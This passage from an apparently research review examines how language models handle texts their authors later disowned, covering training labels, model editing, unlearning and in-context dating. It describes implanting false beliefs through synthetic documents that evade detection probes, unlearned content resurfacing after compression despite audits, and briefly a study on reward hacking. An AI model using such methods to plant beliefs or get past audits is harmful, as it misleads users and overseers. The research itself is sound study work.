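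All the models in the main comparison were given the label when they answered, but only some had trained with labels. Training with labels raised the pass rate on the pairs only slightly, from 6.0% to 7.8% for models with one billion parameters and from 21.4% to 24.1% for models with three billion. Increasing the model's size helped far more, probably because a larger model is better at using a country's name wherever it appears.

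Labels couldn't make up for missing text. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one continent's news out of the training data, the models predicted that continent's articles less well, with or without labels. Similarly, if the corpus doesn't contain an author's later view, a model won't learn that view from a label marking the earlier essay as disowned.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that publication dates could work the same way, so that a model would answer "Who is the president?" differently for different years. They didn't test this, although their news collection records the year of every article.

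### Separating or ordering documents by date

Faro and colleagues sorted web pages from 2013 to 2024 into six two-year slices and trained a separate small model, with 480 million parameters, on each. To answer a question about a given year, their system, TiMoE, combines the predictions of the models up to that year and ignores the later ones. On about 10,000 questions whose answers had changed over time, this reduced errors that came from knowledge of the future by up to 15%. The system was less capable overall, with the best combination averaging 49.6% on eight general tests, compared with 52.5% for a single model trained on all the pages.

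If someone asked what an author thought in 2016, such a system could not mix in an opinion he first published in 2021. It protects less well when the question is what he thinks today, because all six models can then contribute, including those that learned from his older work. The slices also date writing unreliably, because Faro and colleagues sorted pages by when a crawler collected them, which they acknowledge often isn't when someone wrote them.

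A simpler idea is to train one model on documents in date order, so that the latest view comes last. Zhao and Zhu (2026) tested this in *Specialists Learn Faster* with records of 25,000 invented people whose employers and other details changed between 2000 and 2024. Models trained on the records in chronological order did best on the most recent ones and quickly lost the earlier ones. Models trained on the same records in random order did reasonably well on every year.

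The chronological models needed 27–58% fewer training steps to learn a changed fact or a fact about a new person. That is useful to a developer who expects many changes, but such a model may learn what an author thinks now and lose what he wrote before. Zhao and Zhu also designed a way of organising the data that keeps stable older knowledge while leaving recent knowledge easy to change.

Some of the records began with a year, as in "In 2010". The chronological models made little use of it, and Zhao and Zhu explain why by calculating how much the year could reduce the loss:

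(lowest loss without the year) − (lowest loss with the year) = MI(V; Y | I).

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much the year Y helps predict a value V, such as an employer's name, when the model already has I, which identifies the person and the kind of fact. In date order, neighbouring records of one person nearly always list the same employer, so the year adds almost no information. In random order, a record from 2004 may come just before one from 2019, and the model needs the year to predict the right employer. Shuffling a corpus therefore makes written dates more useful, though it may weaken the already faint trace of training order inside the model.

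The same reasoning shows a weakness in standing labels. For the directive, the model can use a label to determine whether to predict "one" or "two". But most copies of a disowned essay have identical wording, so once the model has the first few lines, the word "disowned" hardly helps it predict the rest. Training on these copies therefore does little to teach the model to use the label. The corpus would also need other documents whose content depends on the essay's standing.

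### Learning which source to rely on

In one experiment, documents of this kind changed how much a model learned from later ones. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would internalise more from a source that had proved reliable. A model internalises a statement when it treats the statement as true in answering related questions.

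They used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people, most of whom they gave meaningless aliases such as "xyz". They also made up two tags, here called A and B, to stand for two sources. Each was a random six-character string, so the model could not have learned anything about it before.

1. In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and on questions with answers, all as separate documents. A definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "A xyz Cleopatra". After tag A, the definitions agreed with the answers. For example, the answer to what xyz did was "queen". After tag B, they disagreed. If a definition said that abc was Socrates, the answers about abc described someone else.
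2. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases for different people, some with tag A and some with tag B. There were no questions or answers, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was reliable.
3. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. This time the definitions under both tags were correct, so a model that ignored the tags should have done equally well on both.

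The model answered better when the definition had tag A, the tag that had been reliable, even though nothing in the second stage rewarded it for learning more from those definitions. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learns how much to learn from each source without any special training method. The difference was small but held up across 20 repetitions.

The model still absorbed some content from the unreliable source. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on aliases with a false definition than on aliases with no definition, even though it had also trained on answers that contradicted those definitions. A "disowned" label might therefore weaken an essay's effect on a model, but it probably wouldn't eliminate it.

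In another version, the researchers made the tags correct only some of the time. When tag A went with true definitions half the time, the model ignored the tags. When tag A went with true definitions 95% of the time, the model internalised the occasional false definition under tag A more than the occasional true one under tag B. A developer whose labels are almost all correct should therefore expect the few wrong ones to do more damage, because the model will have learned to rely on the labels.

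The researchers also checked whether the model's activations while it was answering showed which tag had introduced an alias. With the usual word order, they couldn't recover this. The tag seems to have affected what the model learned without leaving a record that the model could use. If standing labels worked the same way, a model might repeat a disowned claim less often and still be unable to tell a user that its author had disowned it.

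When asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with tag A. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this, and the advantage of tag A returned when they combined the two stages. The effect also depended on word order and generally appeared only when the name came last. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at one billion parameters, although a much smaller model trained from scratch on a simple number task also showed it weakly. All the experiments used toy datasets.

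A later paper, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), interprets the result as a kind of inference to an explanation, in which a source's reliability explains why its statements fit the rest of the training data. On this view, a label's effect comes from the evidence around it, which would explain why random strings worked as labels.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested more natural labels. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, on tens of thousands of invented documents that supported a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. The claim came from well-known people and institutions in some versions, and from fictional or unaffiliated sources in others. The source made no difference to how far the model adopted the claim. But the documents all agreed, and no earlier stage of training had shown the model that some of the sources were wrong. The two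 experiments are compatible if a model mostly ignores the names of sources until it has learned from examples that a kind of source is unreliable.

### An example of a labelled document

A useful label would give more than one word about standing. For the chapter on priming in Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, it might read:

> **Author:** Daniel Kahneman
> **Published:** 2011
> **Standing:** disowned in part by the author, 14 February 2017
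> **Reason:** relied too much on small studies
> **No longer claimed:** priming effects are large and reliable
> **Still claimed:** actions can be primed
> **Label last checked:** December 2026

The chapter's text would follow the label, and the loss would be computed only on that text. Developers should repeat the label on every segment of a long document, as Fan's group did in both studies. Otherwise a model would train on most of the chapter without the label.

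The publication date helps with questions about what Kahneman thought in 2011, and the reason indicates which parts of the chapter to doubt. The two lines on what he gave up and what he kept should make a model less likely to conclude that he rejected the whole book or that priming doesn't exist.

The label for Yudkowsky's 1996 post would contain much less, because his blanket notice gives no reason for rejecting this particular post. Even the standing of an essay from 2002 would be uncertain.

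### Obstacles

Someone first has to find the repudiation. This is fairly easy for retracted papers, since OpenAlex flags almost all of them. For essayists and philosophers, a program would have to find disavowals in prefaces, interviews and blog comments, work out which text each one refers to and judge how much of it the author rejected. Using a language model to read every document would take a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues had a model write a two- or three-word topic for each document, which took about 1,500 hours of processor time, roughly as much as training their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Searches that need less computation could narrow down the candidates first, but they would miss disavowals in unusual places.

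Labelling the disowned text also doesn't remove its influence on other texts. Gracia confirmed how 24 later papers used a retracted paper that they cited. Fifteen relied on its results, and none mentioned the retraction. These cases don't show how common the problem is. Such papers are also hard to trace in the peS2o corpus, which omits almost all reference lists. Only 3 of the 3,001 papers that Gracia checked still had one.

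A second difficulty is that standing can change after training. A publication date stays correct, but a paper labelled "in good standing" in June may be retracted in July, and the model will have learned the wrong label. "No retraction found as of June 2026" would at least remain true. Another option is to label documents with permanent identifiers. Fan and colleagues describe 2024 work in which Khalifa and colleagues trained models to cite their training documents by identifier. If that worked reliably for essays, a program could look up an essay's current standing each time the model cited it, and its standing when training ended would matter much less.

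Finally, the model may not learn to use the label, because it does little to help predict an essay's words, and short questions contain few cues for recalling it. Gao and colleagues also did not study how labels interact with the later training that turns a model into an assistant. That training might strengthen the effect of standing labels if it includes questions about authors' current views, or suppress it if the example answers never mention standing.

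### How to test standing labels

A direct test could use invented authors, so that the models couldn't already have learned anything about them. Suppose a researcher creates 4,000 authors, each of whom defends a claim in an early essay. Half of them later disown it. The corpus contains ten copies of every early essay, to imitate the repetition that favours old views. The researcher then trains models with at least a billion parameters on five versions of this corpus:

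| Version | Labels on the essays | Other documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Date | None |
| 3 | Date and standing | None |
| 4 | Date and standing | Questions and answers about the first 2,000 authors that reflect the standing of their essays |
| 5 | Date and randomly assigned standing | The same as in version 4 |

All the test questions would concern the other 2,000 authors. The corpus would contain no disavowals by them, so a model could learn that one of them had changed their mind only from the label. For each author, the researcher would ask the model what the early essay argued, whether the author still agrees with it and whether the claim is true. Some of the disowned claims should be true and some of the endorsed ones false, and other documents in the corpus should provide the evidence. A model that had learned to reject everything marked "disowned" would get the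 third question wrong whenever the disowned claim was true.

The researcher should ask each question with and without the label in the prompt, and again after assistant training. If version 3 did no better than version 2 on questions about whether authors still agree with what they wrote, the standing labels alone would not have helped. The implicit meta-learning results suggest that version 4 has the best chance, because its questions and answers show the model what the labels mean. Version 5 would show whether any improvement came from the labels being correct.

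A second test could use real papers. A developer could label a random half of the roughly 12,200 retracted papers in peS2o and ask the trained model about both halves. Random selection would make the halves about equal in fame and subject, which would avoid a problem with several of the earlier tests on retracted papers. The developer would also need a second model trained without any labels, since labelling one fraudulent paper could make the first model more doubtful about similar papers in the unlabelled half.

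## Can a trained model be corrected or made to forget?

Authors often disown a text after developers have trained models on it. Retraining a large model from scratch costs far too much to do for every repudiation, so researchers have looked for ways to alter a finished model. Knowledge editing changes what the model answers about a particular fact, and unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular texts or facts. A repudiation is difficult for both methods because the model should change its account of what the author thinks now but keep its account of what the author wrote.

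### A layer as a store of facts

Much of the work on editing builds on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran the model on a prompt about the Space Needle and saved its activations. Then they added random noise to the name, which usually spoiled the answer, and restored the saved activations one at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

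Meng and colleagues therefore treated one matrix W in a middle layer as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of numbers that reaches the matrix when the model has just read a subject's name. The product Wk is the value, another list of numbers, which carries what the model has learned about the subject. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Find the key. The researchers put the name after 50 short random openings and averaged the keys, so that the edit would work whatever text came before the name.
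2. Find a new value v. They searched for one that made "Paris" a probable answer, with a penalty for changing how the model continued "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that k retrieves v.

The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Here v − Wk is the gap between the new value and the old one. C describes how the numbers in the stored keys vary together, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v, and of all the matrices that do this, Ŵ fits the other stored facts best. For any other key k′, the output changes by Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀk′, which is small if k′ has little in common with k. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and every key has length 1, the output for a key whose dot product with k is 0.1 changes by a tenth as much as the output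 for k.

Each edit still disturbs other facts a little, and the disturbances add up. A successor to ROME called MEMIT inserts many facts together and balances them against facts that should stay the same. In a series of edits, it adds this change to W:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹.

K₁ contains the keys of the new facts, Kₚ those of earlier edits and K₀ those of the facts to preserve. R is V₁ − WK₁, the gap between the new values V₁ and what the matrix currently returns. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the balancing with a restriction. They built a matrix P that strips out of any change the part that would affect the keys in K₀, which gives

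Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Because ΔK₀ = 0, the edited matrix returns the same values as before for every preserved key.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit made the new answer more probable than the old one for 98.9% of the edited facts, versus 65.7% for MEMIT. But the model's score on facts about closely related subjects, which the edits should not have changed, fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the preserved facts, a sample of 100,000 from Wikipedia, and it is approximate because the method treats very small overlaps as zero.

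### Edits under realistic conditions

Editing methods look much worse when the model has to answer in its own words. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly, edited the model to correct its answers one at a time, and asked the questions again. Across six methods, the edited model gave correct answers 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in the usual tests.

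Two features of the usual tests explain most of the gap. The first is teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier words of the answer while it predicts the next one. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the test supplies "Horacio" and the model only has to add "Coppola". The second is cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any errors after that point. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, as a developer keeping a model up to date would, success fell to about 10%.

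Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's main results at 2,000 edits and then tested larger numbers. For Llama 3 8B, the share of edited facts for which the new answer was more probable than the old one fell from 99% at 2,000 edits to 49% at 5,000, about the rate expected from guessing, and was 69% at 10,000. An older model, GPT-J, recovered almost completely by 10,000 edits, which Suresh and Hariharan couldn't explain. Llama 3 8B also lost general ability, with its score on a broad test of academic knowledge falling from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. AlphaEdit worked poorly from the start on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers are built differently. Making one edit for each of the roughly 12,200 retracted papers in peS2o would require more edits than these tests included.

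Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with eight billion parameters or fewer, so the exact limits may be different for larger ones.

### Training on synthetic documents

A less targeted method is to train the finished model on many invented documents that treat the new claim as true. Slocum and colleagues, whose cake-baking example appeared in the previous section, began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. They then had a language model propose kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and write and revise examples of each. They put the same marker at the start of every synthetic document and mixed 40,000 of them with 40,000 ordinary web pages for training. Without the marker and the web pages, the trained model tended to bring up the new claim in answers to unrelated questions.

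To find out whether a model had internalised a claim or was only repeating it, they measured three things:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the claim in tasks that involve it only indirectly? For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, they asked for software for a smart oven and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** Does the model keep to the claim under challenge? They told it that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against it over four turns.
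- **Internal representation.** Do the model's activations treat the claim like a true statement? They trained probes, simple classifiers that separate activations for true statements from those for false ones, and checked where the new claim fell.

Researchers compared synthetic documents with AlphaEdit and with persuasive system prompts on 24 false claims. Prompting did well on generality, but the prompted models often gave up the claim when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly on all three measures, often establishing one consequence of a claim without the others. Synthetic documents did well on all three unless the claim contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Giving a reasoning model up to about 1,200 tokens to think critically had almost no effect on a claim it had learned from synthetic documents. A stricter probe, trained specifically to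 catch implanted falsehoods, still detected most of them but missed the most plausible ones.

These results are encouraging for repudiations, which are plausible events. One test claim, that the golfer Dustin Johnson had rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, has much the same form as "the author rejected this claim in 2017". The results are less encouraging if the documents are wrong, since the model would keep asserting the error just as firmly when challenged.

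Opinions may also be harder to change than facts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. The researchers hoped this would keep the model from misbehaving more widely once it learned to reward hack, but it did not.

Training on synthetic documents normally requires a new run for each set of claims, and it can damage a model in unrelated ways. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models trained on a single false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones. They instead trained one model on documents about thousands of claims, with each document preceded by its claim, and later put a new claim in the prompt. On simple questions, the original model relied on the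 new claim as if it were its own knowledge in 9% of answers, while the model trained on 10,000 claims did so in 86%. The trained model abandoned the claim more easily when challenged than models trained on one claim at a time.

The 86% figure leaves out answers that named the prompt as their source, because Sutradhar and Roger wanted the model to treat the claim as prior knowledge. Naming the source is better for a repudiation, because the reader can then check who reported the change of mind and when.

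### Three edits for one repudiation

Suppose a model has learned from the priming chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* but not from the comment in which Kahneman took back part of it, the claim that priming effects on behaviour are large and reliable. A developer could edit the model to correct this in three ways, and each should change different answers.

| Question | Edit: "The claim is false" | Edit: "Kahneman rejects the claim" | Edit: "Kahneman held the claim until 2017, then rejected it" |
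|---|---|---|---|
| Are priming effects large and reliable? | Changes to no | Becomes less certain | Becomes less certain |
| What was Kahneman's latest view of the claim? | Stays the same | Changes to rejection | Changes to rejection |
| What did he think of it in 2012? | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| What does the 2011 chapter argue? | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |
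| Did he think actions can be primed at all? | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

After the edit "The claim is false," the model's output would still describe Kahneman as defending the claim, which misrepresents him. That edit also treats a scientific question as settled, when his comment is only evidence about it. The edit "Kahneman rejects the claim" gets his latest view right but gives no date, so the model's output might imply that he never believed the claim. Only the edit with a date gives the whole history, although he may have begun to doubt the claim before he announced the change in 2017.

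ROME and its successors are badly suited to edits that depend on a date. They describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is in" and "Seattle", and replace the object. Recording an author's change of mind requires two objects for the same subject and relation, one for each period. ROME makes this worse by averaging over random openings so that the edit works whatever comes before the name. "In 2012, Kahneman thought" and "In 2018, Kahneman thought" would therefore probably both retrieve the new value.

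These methods also have trouble with the word "not". In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine of them on facts such as the native language (French) of the actress Danielle Darrieux. On one set of facts, they used AlphaEdit to teach Llama 3 8B statements like "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". When asked about these facts, the model gave the answer that the edit had ruled out ("English", in this example) 83% of the time. The edit seems to have linked her name to the word "English" without capturing most of what the sentence said about them. The rate was 36% on another set of facts. The problem was serious for all nine methods.

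An edit saying that Kahneman does not believe priming effects are large could therefore strengthen the association between his name and the claim he gave up. Nobody appears to have tested this with authors' opinions. Stating the new view positively would be safer, for example by saying that he came to think the effects were smaller and less reliable than his chapter suggested.

Some newer methods edit a whole passage into a model, which leaves room for dates and reasons. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes a weakness of this approach. While learning the passage, the model can predict the later facts from the text before them, so it may learn those facts poorly and fail to recall them without that text. The repudiation may be one of those facts, since it comes last in a passage that tells an author's story in order.

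Synthetic documents seem a better fit for the edit with a date. Some could be written as if in 2012 and describe the chapter's argument, others could report the 2017 comment, and encyclopedia entries could cover both. The developer should then ask the model all five questions in the table, because testing only Kahneman's latest view would miss damage to the rest.

### What a rational edit would change

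The table relies on judgements about which answers should follow from an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) that these judgements can be extremely difficult. An editor wants the model to revise its other answers as a rational person would after learning the new fact, and philosophers have disagreed for decades about what that requires. Three of the paper's twelve open problems are especially relevant to repudiations.

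An edit usually comes without its context, including its source. A rational reader would react differently to a comment by Kahneman than to an anonymous post about him, but the edit "Kahneman rejects the claim" is the same in both cases.

The claim that an edit adds can also be true in several ways. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, which doesn't settle whether both are American or both Canadian. Similarly, someone who rejects the claim that priming effects are large may think that they are small, that they don't exist, or that nobody has measured them properly.

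Finally, it may be unclear whose opinion an edit changes. A model learns from many authors who disagree, and some researchers think it is better described as simulating those authors than as having one set of beliefs. A developer handling a repudiation needs to separate the model's account of the author's views from its answers about the subject. In Kahneman's case, the edit should change the account of his views directly, but change the answers about priming only as far as his change of mind is evidence.

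*From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of formal theories of belief change, distinguishes revision, which adds a new belief and adjusts the others to fit, from contraction, which only gives a belief up. Christopher Chabris's disclosure about his chess experiment calls for contraction, because it removed the support for his claim without showing that the claim was false. Editing methods tend to miss this distinction, and an edit that replaces one answer with another can't perform a contraction.

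Models also have trouble with contraction when someone withdraws evidence during a conversation. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten models to choose the candidate who had priority, or otherwise the one with the highest score. After the models answered, they withdrew the statement that candidate B had priority. The models averaged 93.1% accuracy when this changed the right choice, but only 46.7% when B was still right because B also had the highest score. They often dropped a conclusion after losing one reason for it, even though another reason still supported it. Letting them reason briefly before answering raised accuracy in these cases from 46.7% to 74.5%. Training on similar examples also helped substantially, but the improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of problems.

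Hase and colleagues also measured how far an edited model falls short of a rational standard. They trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, on an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. For example, where a person studied affects the person's probable occupation. For each edit they calculated what an ideal reasoner using Bayes' rule would conclude:

p(occupation | person) = Σ p(occupation | school) p(school | person),

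where the sum runs over all the schools the person might have attended. An edit about the school changes the last factor, and so should change the probable occupation.

The edited model gave the new school correctly every time. When the edit should have changed the most probable answer to the related question, the model got that answer right only 1% of the time. One edit changed a woman's university to one whose graduates were mostly politicians, but the model still predicted that she was a Hollywood producer. The model was tiny and the study used only one editing method, so a larger model might do better. But this is the main failure to worry about with repudiations, because a model could learn that an author rejects a claim and still rely on that claim everywhere else.

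Later work answers some of these objections. Slocum and colleagues generate their documents from a long description, which supplies much of the missing context and can also specify which of several possibilities is true. *BeliefShift* (2026) addresses a different gap. It points out that Hase and colleagues were concerned with a model's own beliefs, and instead tests whether a model tracks a user's changing opinions over several conversations. Tracking an author's opinions is a similar task, except that the evidence is spread over years of published writing.

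### Unlearning a claim

A developer might prefer to remove a disowned text altogether. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) describes the aim of unlearning as removing specific knowledge without making the model much worse overall. In a common version, the developer assembles a forget set F of questions and answers to remove and a retain set R of ones to keep, and adjusts the model to reduce

(average over F of log p(a | q)) − λ × (average over R of log p(a | q)),

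where p(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer a to question q. The first part makes the unwanted answers less probable, and the second keeps the others probable. The number λ sets how much the second part counts.

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tried to make a model forget 141 claims from 91 retracted papers in the Dolma corpus. They wrote several questions about each claim, divided them into two sets, trained the model to forget one set, and then tested it on both. If the model had forgotten the claim itself, it should have failed on both sets. They also tested whether it could still answer questions about other details of the retracted papers, claims in the work those papers cited, and general knowledge.

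Applying the method above to the first set lowered OLMo 3 7B's exact answers on that set from 88% to 45%. On the second set, which covered the same claims, exact answers fell only from 85% to 78%. The model had mostly learned to avoid particular answers. Training on the second set instead caused broader forgetting, lowering scores on the first set from 88% to 55%. With another method, Llama 3 8B lost most of its correct answers on both sets, but its score on a test of general knowledge also fell from 65% to 51%.

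### How removed content comes back

Content can also return after unlearning appears to have worked, most easily when the model is compressed. Developers often store a model's parameters with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run, a process called quantization. The most aggressive common form gives each parameter four bits, which allows 16 possible values. Unlearning usually changes each parameter very little, so rounding can cancel the change. For example, if unlearning moves a parameter from 0.32 to 0.34 and the nearest allowed values are 0.3 and 0.4, both the old and new values round to 0.3. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that compression restored more than 80% of the removed knowledge in some settings.

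In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. Storing the model's parameters in eight bits did no harm, but storing them in four bits brought back forgotten content, even in models that had passed an audit. A developer could therefore check the full model, find that it has forgotten the text, and then release a compressed version that hasn't. None of the methods combined strong forgetting with good general performance and resistance to compression.

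Several groups have proposed remedies. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, leave the original parameters unchanged and concentrate the unlearning in a small set of added ones, so the changes are large enough to survive rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a method that keeps memorisation of news articles and books low after compression to four bits. It also notes that other simple attacks can often recover unlearned knowledge, so surviving compression is only a minimum requirement.

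### Forgetting that a text was disowned

Even perfect unlearning would be a poor way to handle most repudiations. A model that had forgotten what Kahneman's chapter argued couldn't explain what he later took back, or warn a user who pasted in a page of the chapter and asked whether it was reliable. It also couldn't tell historians what the old view was. Wittgenstein wanted readers to have the *Tractatus* beside his later book, and a model that had forgotten the *Tractatus* couldn't help them compare the two.

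A model cannot easily unlearn a text and still remember that its author repudiated it, because the two overlap. To answer "What did the author take back?", the model has to state the disowned claim, which training on the forget set makes improbable. A developer could put questions about the text's standing in the retain set, but training would then both raise and lower the probability of the same words. A fair test would check that the model no longer asserts the claim as true and can still report who made it, who withdrew it and why. The tests by Paul and colleagues cover other details of a retracted paper but have no separate set of questions about its retraction.

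Removal makes more sense when the content is dangerous, whatever the author thinks of it now. Developers could remove the instructions for making explosives in *The Anarchist Cookbook* from a model, and its answers could still include the fact that William Powell came to reject the book's central idea. An author may also have a legal claim to have material erased, whether or not erasing it makes the model's answers more accurate.

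## Is it enough to tell the model at the time of the question?

A developer can also leave a trained model as it is and, whenever someone asks about a text, add a note to the context on whether the author still stands by it. This costs far less than retraining or editing. It works very well when a clear label identifies the corrected version, but less well when the context contains several kinds of date, many copies of the old text, or only the old text. Someone has to find the repudiation first, which is much easier for scientific papers than for essays and books.

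### Labelled and unlabelled corrections

The most direct evidence comes from Gracia's tests on 59 corrections to EU law, introduced in the first section. The five models tested have 7 billion to 235 billion parameters. Their error rate without documents was 45%, but with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 60%. The measured rate was 53% for corrections that changed the scope of a rule and 32% for the others, such as corrections to figures. Only one of the 295 answers was "I don't know" or something similar, perhaps because the short prompt pushed the models to answer.

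When Gracia put both passages in the context, the models had to answer A or B, with three different amounts of information.

| Information in the prompt | Chose the corrected passage |
|---|---|
| The two passages | 53.4% |
| The passages, the name of the act and the place in it | 53.4% |
| All of this, plus each passage's date and a label ("original text" or "corrigendum") | 92.9% |

The two scores of 53.4% are close to 50% because the models mostly chose by position rather than at random. Gracia asked about each pair twice, once in each order, and without labels the four larger models answered B 82–95% of the time. A model that always answered B would pick the corrected passage in one of the two orders and so score exactly 50%. Without labels, these four models picked the same passage both times for only 44 of 236 pairs, while random choice would give about 118. With labels, they did so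 for 235 of the 236.

The four larger models were almost always right with labels, but the smallest, Mistral 7B, was right only 65% of the time. When a model had earlier given the erroneous version from memory, it chose the corrected passage 48% of the time without labels and 91% with them.

The test with labels was easy because the word "corrigendum" nearly gave away the answer and the prompt contained just two short passages, both covering the same point. An essay and its author's later notice rarely correspond so closely, and a user may want to know what the essay argued. The test on revised clinical guidelines was closer to ordinary use, and in that test search agents raised some scores and lowered others.

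### When a page has several dates

A web page can have a revision date, when someone last changed the text, and a collection date, when a program fetched a copy. Fetching an old copy today doesn't make its text newer. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models distinguish the two dates. The researchers gave each model excerpts from two versions of a Wikipedia page, with both dates for each version, and asked about a particular day.

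One of their examples is the question of which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025.

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Revision date | 30 August 2024 | 8 July 2025 |
| Team | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Collection date, arrangement 1 | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Collection date, arrangement 2 | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

The answer is Boston in both arrangements, because the texts and revision dates are the same. But on 595 pages, five open-weight models scored 38 to 51 percentage points lower with arrangement 2, where the older version's collection date matches the question. Qwen2.5-72B's score fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. Most of the drop came from models giving the older version's answer instead.

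In arrangement 2 the older version was also the first one collected, so the models might have favoured the earliest copy. To check, Oh and colleagues replaced 17 July with the day before the question, which made the older version the last one collected. On the 497 pages where this was possible, scores still fell by 29 to 40 points. The models seem to have favoured the version whose collection date matched the date in the question. For four of the five models, a collection date that was closer without matching had a similar effect. When both collection dates were months after the date in the question, swapping them lowered scores by at most about 6 points.

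Instructions did little to help. In a test on 128 other pages, Oh and colleagues told the models not to choose by collection time, and the loss was still 38 to 51 points. Losses were above 90 points on records about invented companies and people, so memory wasn't the cause.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did much better. On the same 128 pages, swapping the dates lowered their scores by 0.4 to 2.3 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. With the invented records, Claude lost 14 points at low effort, mainly because the scoring required an exact match and some of its answers were longer or mentioned both versions. Nearly all of them included the right answer. Step-by-step reasoning may partly explain the newer models' better results, since it cut the loss for one open model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 30 points to 11. But another open model that reasons, Nemotron 3 Nano,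 lost 52 points.

### Why "latest date wins" is unsafe

A simple rule for avoiding these errors, such as always using the document with the latest date, can fail. In the hockey example, a rule based on collection dates gives the answer Columbus in arrangement 1, because a program happened to fetch the old page last. The same problem can arise when someone reposts an essay, since a search tool may fetch the new copy after the author's notice.

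Choosing the page with the latest revision date gives the right team for July 2025 but fails on questions about the past. Harris was with Columbus on 1 September 2024, so the newer page gives the wrong team for that day. A better rule is to take the latest version that existed on the day in question. When a program applied this rule before passing the text to the model, scores on questions about the earlier date rose by 15 to 31 points.

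Even that rule can discard useful evidence because, as Oh and colleagues point out, it ignores later corrections. If an editor found on 20 July that the page had named the wrong team on 16 July, the rule would still use the mistaken version. For a question about what Daniel Kahneman thought of priming in 2012, the rule would select his 2011 chapter and leave out his 2017 comment. The chapter is the right source for what he had said by then, but a model asked whether the evidence was already weak in 2012 needs the comment, in which he explains what he had overlooked.

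Search tools could also leave out collection dates when the model doesn't need them. In one comparison, adding the pages' real collection date lowered the five models' scores by 4 to 15 points, although the drop was statistically clear for only three of them. Unlike the swapped dates, the collection date was the same for both versions, so it couldn't help the model choose between them.

### Repetition within the context

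The second difficulty is that a search may return five copies of an essay and only one notice disowning it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models choose between conflicting sources. They wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, places and things that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. They attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users, and asked each model which detail was right.

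For each pair, they measured how much the sources changed the answer:

SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources).

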